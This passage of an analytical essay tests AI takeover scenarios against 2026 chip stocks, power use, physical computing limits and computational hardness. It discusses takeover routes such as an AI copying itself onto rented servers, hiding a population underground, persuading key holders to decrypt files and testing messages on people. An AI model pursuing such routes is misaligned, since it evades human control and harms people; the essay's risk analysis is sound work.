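The other objection is that the stories assume too much computing. Karnofsky considers a world in which people keep human-level AI on a tiny share of the available computers. One AI that gained access to enough servers could make a few copies of itself, earn money with human allies and rent more machines. If running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP/s, the first needs a tenth of an H100. Karnofsky still expects the AI to build up a huge population before any confrontation, so this version needs the same amount of computing, but later and paid for with the AI's own earnings.

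Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the number of AI copies matters. On the book's website, in *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, they argue that one running copy of an AI could be far more capable than one person. A superintelligent AI also wouldn't have to build a civilisation from nothing, since it could start with the computers, robots and laboratories people have already built. If many copies were needed, they would be easy to get. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that about 200,000 copies of GPT-5 were running at any given time in August 2025.

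That is the number of copies OpenBrain has in March 2027, although GPT-5's copies ran more slowly and worked for separate customers. GPT-5 did not take over the world, so one can tell little about the risk of takeover from the number of copies without knowing what each copy can do.

Huge numbers of AI copies may also be hard to use. A company that suddenly gained 300 million workers would have to find work for them, and new products would still need prototypes, trials, customers and often a regulator's approval. OpenBrain's fourfold speed-up from its first 200,000 copies is an example of diminishing returns.

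This objection is the stronger of the two, and it lowers the computing requirement. All four stories give an amount of computing that their writers think would be enough for AI to win, or at least pose a serious threat. None gives a minimum, and nobody knows how to calculate one, because it depends on how much better than people each copy of the AI is.

### The world's AI chips in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were in operation. It expects the total to grow two- to threefold in 2026, which would mean 32 to 48 million in operation at the end of the year. Dean's forecast, made in April 2025, was 40 million. At full 16-bit speed, 40 million H100s perform 4 × 10^22 FLOP/s. At that rate, all the AI chips in the world would need about nine and a half months for Karnofsky's training run.

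The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the power needed for 15 million H100-equivalents at over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses. OpenAI's data centres drew about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent at the end of 2025. At that rate, 40 million H100-equivalents would need 44 gigawatts, though newer chips use less power. *AI 2027* puts worldwide AI power use at 38 gigawatts in 2026.

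Karnofsky's army would occupy about four-fifths of these chips, far more than any single company has. OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI thinks the five best-equipped developers together had less than half. One company could have enough chips for each of the other stories. Sable's 200,000 H100s are fewer than the 300,000 H100-equivalents in Colossus 1, a single data centre that Anthropic has agreed to rent from xAI. OpenBrain's workforce would take up 1% to 2.5% of the world's AI chips.

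Chips rarely run at full speed. Dean assumed that OpenAI's chips ran at about 10% of full speed when serving customers in 2024. Using shorter numbers can make up for much of the loss, since Nvidia's Rubin is almost nine times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The table ignores both effects and counts every chip at full 16-bit speed. The number of "minds" is the number of copies multiplied by their speed relative to a human's, taking ten words a second as human speed and, for Sable, one word per vector. The row for Amodei assumes a million copies and 10^14 FLOP/s per mind. Power per H100-equivalent is 1.1 kilowatts for Karnofsky and Amodei, 1.45 for Sable, and 0.55 for OpenBrain's copies, which is Dean's forecast. The last column is the share of a world stock of 40 million.

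| Story | Copies and speed | Minds at human speed | H100-equivalents | FLOP/s | Power | Share of 2026 stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | 317 million at human speed | 317 million | 32 million | 3 × 10^22 | 35 GW | 80% |
| Sable | One system on 200,000 chips | 2 million | 200,000 | 2 × 10^20 | 0.29 GW | 0.5% |
| *AI 2027*, first quarter of 2027 | 300,000 at 17 times | 5 million | 400,000 | 4 × 10^20 | 0.22 GW | 1% |
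| *AI 2027*, second quarter | 400,000 at 22 times | 9 million | 600,000 | 6 × 10^20 | 0.33 GW | 1.5% |
| *AI 2027*, third quarter | 500,000 at 27 times | 14 million | 800,000 | 8 × 10^20 | 0.44 GW | 2% |
| *AI 2027*, fourth quarter | 600,000 at 32 times | 19 million | 1 million | 10^21 | 0.55 GW | 2.5% |
| *AI 2027*, whole company, fourth quarter | As above, plus training, experiments and customers | – | 15 million | 1.5 × 10^22 | 10 GW | 38% |
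| Amodei | 1 million at 10 to 100 times | 10 to 100 million | 1 to 10 million | 10^21 to 10^22 | 1 to 11 GW | 2.5% to 25% |

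## How far below the limits do those needs lie?

The largest need in the comparison of stories is Karnofsky's, so it makes the hardest test. His several hundred million human-level AIs, rounded to 300 million and running at 10^14 FLOP/s each, need

3 × 10^8 × 10^14 = 3 × 10^22 FLOP/s.

The limits on speed and memory depend on how much matter the computer contains, so this comparison uses the case Lloyd worked out, one kilogram in one litre. This is a severe test, because 300 million minds would not have to run on a single kilogram.

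### Speed

At 1,000 bit operations per FLOP, the copies need 3 × 10^25 bit operations per second. The ultimate laptop performs 5.4 × 10^50 per second, which is 1.8 × 10^25 times as many, or about 25 orders of magnitude more.

The same sum can be done backwards, to find the least energy that would be fast enough. Lloyd's limit is 6 × 10^33 operations per second for each joule a computer holds:

3 × 10^25 ÷ (6 × 10^33) = 5 × 10^-9 joules.

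The rest energy of a proton is 1.5 × 10^-10 joules, so 33 protons, with about the mass of one sulphur atom, would suffice. The number rises to 66 at the slower rate that applies to long computations, and to about 130 under Bremermann's limit. Jordan's quantum computer, which is not bound by the theorem behind these figures, would need even less energy.

A kilogram of ordinary matter with its atoms intact has a lower ceiling, about 10^40 operations per second, but that is still 3 × 10^14 times what the copies need. Three picograms of such matter, the weight of a few bacteria, would be fast enough.

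### Memory

Karnofsky doesn't say how much memory each copy needs, so the figure used here, 10^12 bits (125 gigabytes), is an assumption. As a rough check, Dean's hypothetical 2027 chip uses 16 terabytes to run 440 copies that share one set of weights. That is 36 gigabytes per copy, and the assumed figure is about three times as large. If each copy instead stored its own 10-trillion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter, it would need 4 × 10^13 bits, forty times the assumed amount.

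300 million copies of 10^12 bits each need 3 × 10^20 bits. The Bekenstein bound for a kilogram in a litre is 1.6 × 10^42 bits, more than 10^21 times as much. The ultimate laptop's 2.1 × 10^31 bits are 7 × 10^10 times what the copies need.

One bit per atom is a much lower limit, but a more believable one. A kilogram holds about 10^25 atoms, so at one bit each it could store only about 33,000 times what the copies need. The copies would fill 30 milligrams of matter, roughly a grain of rice. Lloyd noted in 2000 that the area a computer needs to store a bit had shrunk by a factor of 10^8 in fifty years, and he thought a similar improvement over the next fifty was "not inconceivable".

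The one-kilogram black hole has too little memory. Its 3.8 × 10^16 bits would hold 38,000 copies, about one eight-thousandth of the number the story requires. A black hole's memory grows with the square of its mass, so a hole of about 90 kilograms could hold them all. The shortage comes from extreme compression, and the same kilogram spread over a litre would have enough memory.

A working computer has to meet the speed and memory requirements together, and memory needs more energy. The energy of 33 protons is enough for the speed, but the Bekenstein bound limits a litre containing that much energy to 9 × 10^16 bits. Lloyd's hot gas of photons gives a more definite answer, because its memory can be calculated directly and grows as the ¾ power of its energy. Scaled down from a kilogram, the formula gives 3 × 10^20 bits for a litre containing about 300 joules of light at 140,000 kelvin. A three-kilowatt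 kettle uses that much energy in a tenth of a second. Those 300 joules would also allow about 2 × 10^36 operations per second, far more than the copies need.

The individual bits would not need to be fast either. If the work were spread over 3 × 10^20 bits, each bit would take part in 100,000 operations per second, while a bit stored on an atom could take part in about 10^15 per second.

### Energy

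At room temperature, Landauer's limit allows 3.5 × 10^20 erasures per joule. If each FLOP erases 10 bits, as Davidson and colleagues assume, the copies erase 3 × 10^23 bits a second:

3 × 10^23 ÷ (3.5 × 10^20) = 860 watts.

That is about one kilowatt, the power of a small electric heater, for a population nearly the size of the United States'. With 1,000 erasures per FLOP, the minimum is 86 kilowatts, about the full power of a family car's engine.

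The higher figure is the minimum for circuits that lose a bit at every gate, as ordinary ones mostly do.

On present chips the same work takes gigawatts. An H100 performs 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s on 8-bit numbers, by the specification that Epoch AI uses, so 3 × 10^22 FLOP/s takes 15 million of them. (The earlier figure of 32 million assumed 16-bit numbers, at half the speed.) One GB200 counts as 2.53 H100s and draws 2,090 watts once installed:

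15.2 million ÷ 2.53 = 6 million chips

6 million × 2,090 watts = 12.5 gigawatts.

This leaves out cooling. According to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), less than half of the power an AI data centre consumes goes to the chips. Epoch AI multiplies the chips' rated power by 2.5 to cover everything else. This gives an estimate of about 30 gigawatts for all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, close to New York State's peak demand.

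GB200s would use about 15 million times the minimum energy if each FLOP takes 10 erasures, and about 150,000 times the minimum if it takes 1,000. Each copy would use 42 watts on present chips and between 3 and 300 microwatts at Landauer's limit. A human brain uses 20 watts, so the brains of 300 million people use 6 gigawatts, about half of what the AIs would need. If ordinary chips reached the efficiency limit that Ho and colleagues estimate, they could run the copies with 16-bit numbers on about 100 megawatts, the power used by one data centre of moderate size.

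These chip counts assume the chips run at full speed. At 10% of full speed, which is Dean's figure for OpenAI's chips in 2024, the copies would need 60 million GB200s. The physical minimum would stay the same because it depends on the operations performed, not on how long chips wait for data.

Heat also sets a minimum size. Karnofsky suggests on Cold Takes that AIs could keep a huge population in a relatively small space, perhaps underground. Six million GB200s, at 72 to a rack, would fill 83,000 fridge-sized racks drawing 150 kilowatts each, which would be hard to hide. Stored at one bit per atom, the population would fit in a grain of rice, but the grain would get too hot if it also ran the population by ordinary logic. To shed 860 watts by radiation alone from its 33 square millimetres of surface, it would have to be at about 4,600 kelvin, and silicon boils at about 3,500. A machine at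 room temperature, radiating into cold space, would need about 2 square metres of surface for the 860 watts and 190 square metres for the 86 kilowatts.

Reversible computing would in principle remove most of that heat, leaving only the heat from erasing errors. At one error in 10^10 operations, the highest rate the ultimate laptop could tolerate, the 300 million copies would produce 3 × 10^15 wrong bits a second, and erasing them at room temperature would take at least 9 microwatts. A real reversible machine would use vastly more. Still, the ultimate laptop would shine as brightly as the Sun at the same error rate, which gives an idea of how little computing the scenario involves by physical standards.

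### The smallest story

Sable's 200,000 chips provide 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, which is 150 times less. That is 2 × 10^23 bit operations per second, which would need less than a quarter of a proton's rest energy. Counting Sable as 2 million minds with 10^12 bits each gives 2 × 10^18 bits. At one bit per atom, these would fit in a fifth of a milligram, but they are about 50 times what the one-kilogram black hole could hold. Landauer's limit for the computation is 6 watts at 10 erasures per FLOP and 570 watts at 1,000. On GB200s using 8-bit numbers, the work would take 40,000 chips and 84 megawatts.

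Chipmakers now produce that much computing power in days. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, or 200,000 about every nine days.

The table gives the headroom for both stories. For speed and memory, headroom is the ceiling divided by the need. For energy, it is the power GB200s would draw divided by the minimum power. The last row compares the needs with the world's stock of about 40 million H100-equivalents, using 8-bit numbers.

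| Limit | Ceiling | Headroom for 300 million copies | Headroom for Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed: ultimate laptop | 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second | 2 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^27 |
| Speed: 1 kg of ordinary matter | 10^40 operations per second | 3 × 10^14 | 5 × 10^16 |
| Memory: Bekenstein bound, 1 kg in 1 litre | 1.6 × 10^42 bits | 5 × 10^21 | 8 × 10^23 |
| Memory: ultimate laptop | 2.1 × 10^31 bits | 7 × 10^10 | 10^13 |
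| Memory: one bit per atom, 1 kg | 10^25 bits | 33,000 | 5 million |
| Memory: 1 kg black hole | 3.8 × 10^16 bits | None (8,000 times too small) | None (50 times too small) |
| Energy: Landauer's limit, 10 erasures per FLOP | 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP per joule | 15 million | 15 million |
| Energy: Landauer's limit, 1,000 erasures per FLOP | 3.5 × 10^17 FLOP per joule | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| All AI chips, end of 2026 | 40 million H100-equivalents | 2.6 | 400 |

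### How wrong the inputs could be

The least certain number here is Karnofsky's estimate of 10^14 FLOP/s for running one copy. For speed, the headroom in the table is also the factor by which his estimate could be too low before the copies reached the limit. Each of the 300 million copies would have to need 2 × 10^39 FLOP/s to reach the limit of the ultimate laptop, and 3 × 10^28 to reach the limit for a kilogram of ordinary matter. For memory, at one bit per atom, the threshold is 3 × 10^16 bits per copy, or about 4,000 terabytes. These thresholds assume a single kilogram of matter. The 83,000 racks would weigh over a tonne each, and that much matter would raise the speed limits by another eight orders of magnitude.

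Existing hardware leaves a much smaller margin. If each copy needed only three times as much computation as Karnofsky assumed, the world's AI chips couldn't run 300 million at once. The 2026 price of Claude Opus 4.6, counting the text an agent reads, suggests 1.8 × 10^15 FLOP/s per mind, which is 18 times his figure. At that rate, the copies would need about 270 million H100-equivalents, nearly seven times the world's stock, and would draw 225 gigawatts if run on GB200s. Landauer's minimum would rise to 15 kilowatts, or 1.5 megawatts at the higher erasure count. An error of that size is quite likely, and it would rule out the scenario on today's chips while barely changing how far the scenario lies below the physical limits.

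The error could be much larger, since Carlsmith gives up to a 10% chance that matching the brain takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s, ten million times the assumed rate. At 10^21, the copies need 3 × 10^32 bit operations per second, which is 18 orders of magnitude below the limit for the ultimate laptop and more than seven below the limit for ordinary matter. But even at Landauer's limit, they would need 8.6 gigawatts at 10 erasures per FLOP and 860 gigawatts at 1,000, which is seven times the average that Ostrovsky gives for all US industry in 2025. On GB200s, they would need about 10^17 watts, equal to most of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

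By then, however, the scenario would already have failed because the AI could run too few copies of itself to outnumber a government. If one copy needs 10^21 FLOP/s, the hardware that did 10^30 FLOP of training in a year can run only 32 copies.

Finally, suppose that several of the estimates are too low at once. Each copy needs 10^21 FLOP/s, a FLOP takes 10,000 bit operations, and there are 300 billion copies, all running at a hundred times human speed. Together these changes raise the requirement by a factor of 10^13, to 3 × 10^38 bit operations per second. One kilogram of ordinary matter could in principle still perform about thirty times that many, and the ultimate laptop could perform about 10^12 times as many. But if every operation erased a bit, the machine would give off at least 8.6 × 10^17 watts, about five times the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

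Energy becomes the limiting factor first. The limits on speed and memory apply to a given mass, and matter is plentiful, so a heavier computer can make up a shortage of either. Landauer's limit sets a minimum energy for erasing each bit, whatever the computer's mass, so an energy shortage can be met only by erasing fewer bits or supplying more power.

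## Would any step in a takeover need more than physics allows?

A takeover can need far less computing in total than physics allows and still fail on a single step. For some problems, the number of possibilities grows so quickly with the problem's size that no computer could check them all. Other steps, such as waiting for a message to arrive or an experiment to finish, take time that extra computing doesn't shorten. These limits matter only if a takeover would require such a step.

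### Searching every possibility

Chess has about 10^120 possible sequences of moves, according to a figure Bremermann took from the AI researcher Marvin Minsky. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at Bremermann's speed limit for as long as the Earth has existed, could process about 10^93 bits. Even if one bit were enough to examine each sequence, the computer would cover only one sequence in 10^27. A mosaic of 100 by 100 black or white tiles has even more possibilities, with 2^10,000 patterns, or about 10^3,010.

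Such a computer could not solve even some quite small problems by exhaustive search. It could just manage 300 yes-or-no choices, which have about 2 × 10^90 combinations, but every further choice doubles the number, and 310 choices are too many. The ultimate laptop is 25 orders of magnitude faster than Karnofsky's 300 million AIs need to be, but because of this doubling, the extra speed would cover only 84 more choices in an exhaustive search.

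Bremermann concluded that speed alone would not solve the problems of pattern recognition and theorem proving. Computers now do both, using methods that ignore almost all the possibilities. Chess programs don't enumerate every possible game either. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, compares Komodo, a leading chess program of 2016, with Magnus Carlsen at his peak. Their ratings imply that Komodo would score about 94% in single games and win 99.8% of five-game matches. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out that perfect chess is infeasible but very strong chess takes little computation.

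Another example is the travelling-salesman problem, the problem of finding the shortest tour through a set of cities. With 85,900 cities, there are roughly 10^386,500 possible tours. Gwern reports that programs have found the shortest tour for a problem of that size, and a tour within 0.05% of the shortest possible length for a map of 1.9 million cities.

### Guessing keys

A cipher scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a string of bits, so an attacker who knows nothing else can try every possible string. The table shows what that would take if testing a key needed only one bit operation and one erasure. A real test needs thousands of operations, so the table understates what the attack would require.

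| | 128-bit key | 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| Possible keys | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.2 × 10^77 |
| Time on all the world's AI chips of 2026 | 270,000 years | 9 × 10^43 years |
| Time on 1 kg of ordinary matter | 0.03 seconds | 4 × 10^29 years |
| Time on the ultimate laptop | 0.6 picoseconds | 7 × 10^18 years |
| Least heat at room temperature | 10^18 joules | 3 × 10^56 joules |

The laws of physics allow someone to guess a 128-bit key by brute force. The minimum heat this would produce is about equal to the energy that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would use in a year. But guessing a 256-bit key would take the ultimate laptop about half a billion times the present age of the universe, and the erasures would take almost three trillion times the energy that the Sun gives off in its whole life. Running the computer at 3 kelvin, the temperature of deep space, would cut that energy only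 by a factor of a hundred.

A reversible computer could avoid the heat but would still need the time. A quantum computer running Grover's search algorithm could find a 256-bit key in about 2^128 steps, the square root of the number of possible keys, but it has to do them largely one after another. At 10^15 steps a second, the rate Lloyd allows for a single atom, that takes about 10^16 years.

The shortcuts that work for chess don't work against a good cipher. The second-best move in a chess position may be almost as good as the best one, but a key with a single wrong bit produces only gibberish, so an attacker can't start from a poor guess and improve it.

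Intruders rarely guess encryption keys. Gwern lists other methods that Edward Snowden's leaks revealed at the US National Security Agency. The agency planted bugs in computers while they were in the post, tapped the private cables between Google's data centres and stole keys by hacking. It could also read data that had already been decrypted. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* cites IBM's finding that human error causes most data breaches. An AI could use the same weaknesses to get into a computer system.

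### Finding a shorter way in

The figures for guessing apply only if guessing is the best attack on a cipher. In *What AI Cannot Solve*, Zhang (2026) argues that AI threatens cryptography mainly by discovering new algorithms, and less by adding computing power. The widely used RSA system, for instance, depends on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers whose product is part of the public key. Anyone who could factor that product quickly could calculate the private key without guessing. Nobody has proved that no fast factoring method exists.

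AI has already found some new attacks. Zhang cites Anthropic's July 2026 results against HAWK, a candidate for a new signature standard, and a weakened version of the common cipher AES. Neither result endangered a system in use. In November, Anthropic published a quantum attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards meant to withstand quantum computers. A panel of cryptographers estimated that the attack would take far more than 2^1000 operations, or over 10^301, which is too many for even Bremermann's Earth-sized computer (Martin, 2026, *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). The panel expects researchers to find more efficient versions, but doesn't know whether any will be efficient enough to matter.

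Other discoveries are still secret. On 2 December 2026, American agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed findings that affect some of the cryptography in use but pose no immediate, widespread threat. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, notes that two days later the government still hadn't named the affected algorithms, so outsiders can't tell how much easier the new attacks are than guessing keys. Physics firmly protects against trying 2^256 keys, but not against a mathematical method that makes most of the trials unnecessary.

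### Simulating molecules and societies

An AI designing a drug or a weapon might want to calculate exactly what a molecule will do. This is difficult because a full description of a group of quantum particles needs a separate number for every joint state, and *n* two-state particles have 2^*n* joint states. At 64 bits per number, the ultimate laptop's entire memory could hold a full description of 98 such particles, and a memory at the Bekenstein bound could hold one of 134. A caffeine molecule has 102 electrons, each with many more than two possible states.

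Chemists therefore use approximations. Gwern quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who sees chemistry as a warning to anyone expecting runaway AI. Computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of trillions since computational chemistry began in the 1950s, but the work is still hard. Even the fastest methods, which are also the least accurate, take four times as long when the problem doubles in size.

But Naam also mentioned protein folding, which is exponentially hard in some cases. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 has since predicted the structures of about 200 million proteins, after learning from experimentally measured structures. It didn't need to solve the general problem, because evolved proteins fold reliably and are far from the worst case.

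The common approximations treat each electron as moving in an average field made by the others. They become unreliable when the electrons' movements are closely linked, as in the clusters of metal atoms inside some enzymes. In those cases, an AI could make the substance and measure it. It might also use a quantum computer, which represents the electrons' joint states directly and so needs a number of qubits roughly proportional to the size of the molecule.

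Chaotic systems are a harder case because two almost identical starting points soon lead to very different outcomes. Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, counts this among the basic limits on AI, since measurements of finite precision allow prediction only a limited time ahead. If errors double every two days, making every measurement a thousand times more precise extends the forecast by only about twenty days. More computing doesn't extend the forecast once measurement error is what limits it.

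Nobody knows how to write equations for a society, but there is little reason to think a society is easier to predict than the weather. People also react to forecasts about themselves. A takeover plan that depended on exactly how millions of people would behave a year later would therefore be fragile, however intelligent the planner.

An AI planning a takeover has less need for long forecasts if it can intervene as events unfold. Gwern recalls a remark attributed to John von Neumann, that we will predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones. An AI could test a message on a thousand people before sending it to everyone, for example, and change its plan if something went wrong. In an online reply to Gwern, a complexity theorist with the username lazygraduatestudent accepts that AI may never predict chaotic systems really well, but says this wouldn't stop it from killing everyone.

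### Thinking ten thousand times faster

Physics seems to allow a greater advantage in speed of thought than in anything else. Yudkowsky and Soares's website makes the case in *How smart could a superintelligence get?* A transistor can switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times. If reproducing the effect of one firing takes a thousand transistor operations, one after another, a machine running at a billion operations a second could reproduce a million firings in a row each second, 10,000 times as many as a neuron.

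The thousand is a guess, which the website calls generous. It covers the information a neuron passes on when it fires, but not the operations that determine whether it fires. Nobody knows how long a chain of operations that takes, though the website's guess is not much more than a thousand. The argument also assumes that hardware can do everything a brain does in parallel without slowing down the chain.

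Present AI is far slower than this. Claude Opus 5 runs at about four times a person's speed, and at that rate a chip with the H100's clock goes through 34 million cycles per token. A model thinking 10,000 times as fast as a person would have to produce about 130,000 tokens a second, or one every 13,500 cycles.

Much of the present delay comes from moving data. If Dean's 10-trillion-parameter model had to read all its weights for each token, thinking at that speed would take the full memory bandwidth of more than 900 of his hypothetical 2027 chips. The chips would also have to exchange results quickly. In a model with a hundred layers that run one after another, each layer would have about 75 nanoseconds. Light travels 22 metres in that time, so the chips would have to fit in a large room.

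None of this is physically impossible, but faster thought needs more hardware. At Karnofsky's 10^14 FLOP/s for a human-level mind, one copy running 10,000 times faster needs 1,000 H100s at full speed, the same as 10,000 ordinary copies. At much higher speeds, heat becomes a problem. At 10^15 operations a second, the rate for a bit stored on an atom, a mind could by the website's arithmetic think ten billion times faster than ours. The whole mind would have to be less than a third of a millimetre across to keep its signals in step. If it erased 10 bits per FLOP, it would give off at least 29 kilowatts of heat from a space the size of a grain of sand.

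The takeover stories ask for much less, at most 100 times human speed.

### Waiting for the world

A very fast mind would find everything else slow. Light in an optical fibre takes about 0.1 seconds to travel halfway round the Earth, which would feel like 17 minutes to a mind 10,000 times faster than ours. The table converts some other waits in the same way, using rough typical times.

| Event | Actual time | Felt at 10 times human speed | Felt at 10,000 times |
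|---|---|---|---|
| Signal halfway round the Earth | 0.1 seconds | 1 second | 17 minutes |
| Person speaking a sentence | 5 seconds | 50 seconds | 14 hours |
| Bacterium dividing | 20 minutes | 3 hours | 139 days |
| Existing factory making a batch of chips | 3 months | 2.5 years | 2,500 years |
| Builders finishing a new chip factory | 3 years | 30 years | 30,000 years |

Signal delay would prevent a mind running at such a speed from thinking as a single unit across the planet, but separate copies could still cooperate by working independently and exchanging messages. People ran empires when letters took weeks to arrive, so AIs could presumably coordinate with a delay that felt like 17 minutes. The delay between two data centres 100 kilometres apart would feel like five seconds.

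Experiments and factories are a more serious obstacle. Suppose a research project takes people nine years of thinking and one year of experiments. A mind 10,000 times faster would finish the thinking in eight hours, but the project would still take a year, so the gain would be tenfold. If half the work were experiments, the gain would be only twofold. The AI could run experiments in parallel or use the thinking time to choose better ones, but it couldn't make cells grow 10,000 times faster.

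*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that extra reasoning brings diminishing returns in the real world, because reliable information is limited and collecting more takes physical effort. On this view, no AI could collect more information alone, however much computing power it had. AI agents also did significantly worse than people on open-ended research questions, even with plenty of computing power.

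This is a good reason to doubt stories in which an AI perfects a new technology just by thinking for an afternoon. It is a weaker objection to a takeover by AIs that already have people, laboratories and robots working for them. In *AI 2027*, for example, the AIs spend years building a robot economy before they take over.

An AI would also need a source of chips. *What are the limits of superintelligence?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls it unrealistic that an AI would seize a chip factory and make its own hardware. It would be more likely to buy chips, so its growth would depend on what factories could already make.

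### The argument from computational hardness

Some writers think that mathematics limits AI more tightly than physics does. Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, an essay from an investment firm, argues that people who fear superintelligence grant it godlike powers that no computer could have. "Intelligence" has no agreed technical meaning, but computer scientists measure how hard a problem is by how the time needed to solve it grows with its size. They can quickly check an answer to an NP-complete problem, one of a large family that includes a version of the travelling-salesman problem, but they know no fast method that always finds one. A fast method for any one of these problems would give a fast method for all of them.

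Most experts believe that no method can quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP. If they are right, a more intelligent AI couldn't find such a method either, because the conjecture covers every possible algorithm. The essay concludes that an AI would face hard problems just as we do.

Gwern disputes each assumption this argument needs. It assumes that the tasks that matter are computationally hard, so that even the best agent can solve only slightly larger cases than its rivals. It also assumes that solving slightly larger cases brings only slightly greater rewards, and that those rewards don't accumulate.

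Complexity results mostly concern exact answers in the worst case and leave out constant factors. One machine can be a million times faster than another even when both face the same exponential growth. Small advantages can also be decisive, as in chess, where slightly better moves add up to near-certain victory. An AI that was no better than a person at any single task could still run as a million copies.

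The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, argues that to defeat humanity, robots would only need better rules of thumb than our own imperfect ones, not a fast way to solve every NP problem. Computational hardness limits humans and machines alike, so it can't show that machines will stay close to the human level.

Results about what computers cannot do at all have the same weakness. Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly predict, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. As Zhang explains, this rules out a method that works for all cases, but individual cases may be easy. An AI checking its own code could answer "don't know" when a case was too difficult, then rewrite the program.

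Lazygraduatestudent still has a point in arguing that many problems are difficult in practice as well as in theory, and that approximation doesn't always help. In 3-SAT, for example, the task is to find yes-or-no settings that satisfy every condition on a list, where each condition can be satisfied in any of three ways. Random settings satisfy seven-eighths of the conditions on average. Johan Håstad proved in the 1990s that, unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee to beat that fraction by any fixed margin, even when there are settings that satisfy every condition.

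Conjectures about hardness can also turn out to be false. Many theorists accepted the exponential time hypothesis, which *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes as the claim that such problems take exponential time in the worst case. AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a method whose running time grows more slowly than 2^(*cn*) for every *c* above zero, where *n* is the number of yes-or-no settings.

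The refutation changed very little in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that even the better of the two versions of OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses. The ultimate laptop can store only about 2^104 bits, and the refutation doesn't let any computer solve any problem faster. Whether they are encouraging or not, theorems about how running time grows as problems become arbitrarily large reveal little about the problems a machine will actually face.

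Computational hardness prevents some feats, such as guessing a 256-bit key or forecasting a chaotic system far ahead, but none of them seems necessary for a takeover. The Pebblebed essay's more practical idea is to build barriers around AI out of hard problems, as cryptographers do. A strong cipher could keep an AI from reading an encrypted file, but it would not stop the AI from persuading someone with the key to open it.

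## Which limits would a takeoff meet, and in what order?

A takeoff, unlike a takeover, has no end point and could continue until it meets a limit. We know at least roughly how far away the physical limits are, but how soon AI would reach them depends on growth rates, which are much less certain.

### Chips, memory, electricity and permission

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from September 2025, forecasts that the stock will grow about 2.3-fold a year until 2030. At that rate, it would grow from 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 1.1 billion at the end of 2030. If it kept tripling each year, it would reach 3.2 billion.

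The compute used in the largest training runs has grown by a factor of four to five a year since 2010, faster than the world's stock of AI chips. If this continues, the largest run of 2030 will use about 10^29 FLOP, a thousand times as much as the largest run of 2025. Developers now spend about two months on a run. Finishing the 2030 run in that time would take 19 million H100s at full speed, about half the world's stock in 2026.

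Epoch AI explains that training compute can grow faster than chip production for a while because one of the largest runs uses only about 2.5% of the world's AI chips. But on these trends that share roughly doubles every year, so a single run would need every AI chip in the world after five to seven years. If the stock of chips keeps tripling every year, training compute could keep growing at its current rate for about nine years.

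More processors help only if memory keeps up, as in Dean's example of a 2027 chip. Memory makers must therefore expand along with processor makers, and a shortage of either product leaves the other idle.

The availability of electricity is already a binding constraint on AI, according to the market-research company Gartner, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than conventional data center hardware*. Gartner expects all the world's data centres to use 565 terawatt-hours in 2026, 26% more than in 2025, and over 1,200 in 2030. That works out to growth of about 21% a year after 2026.

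Epoch AI projects much faster growth for AI alone, about 60% a year. The AI chips sold by the end of 2025 need about 30 gigawatts, including cooling and other overheads. At 60% a year, that becomes 315 gigawatts at the end of 2030. Running continuously for a year, those chips would use 2,800 terawatt-hours, more than twice Gartner's forecast for all data centres. Epoch AI cautions that the chips would draw the full 30 gigawatts only if they all ran at full power at once. Even if real consumption is half the 2030 projection, AI alone would use more than Gartner's total. Either AI's growth will slow sharply or utilities will have to supply much more than Gartner expects.

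The 2025 forecast also seems to underestimate AI's electricity use. It projected that AI would use 1.2% of the world's electricity in 2030, or 2.4% if consumption doubled every year. The AI chips of late 2025 would already use about 1.1% if they ran at full power all year.

By 2030 the largest training runs may need 10 gigawatts each, more than all but the biggest power stations produce. Developers can spread a run over several sites and install solar panels with batteries, or off-grid gas generators. Construction has been quick so far. The record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years.

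Each site also needs permits. Residents who object can delay or stop a data centre even when the developer has the money, the chips and the power. Spreading a training run over more sites makes it easier to find electricity, but more communities then have to agree.

Epoch AI considers none of the technical obstacles clearly large enough to stop the trend before 2030. The forecast's main uncertainty is whether investors will keep paying, since the hardware for the biggest runs would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

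### Chip efficiency and waste heat

More efficient chips ease the shortage of electricity. If efficiency keeps improving at the recent pace of 40% a year, ordinary chips have about fifteen years of improvement left, and Landauer's limit is about 45 years away. But AI's energy use has been growing despite these gains, so they only postpone the limits on power.

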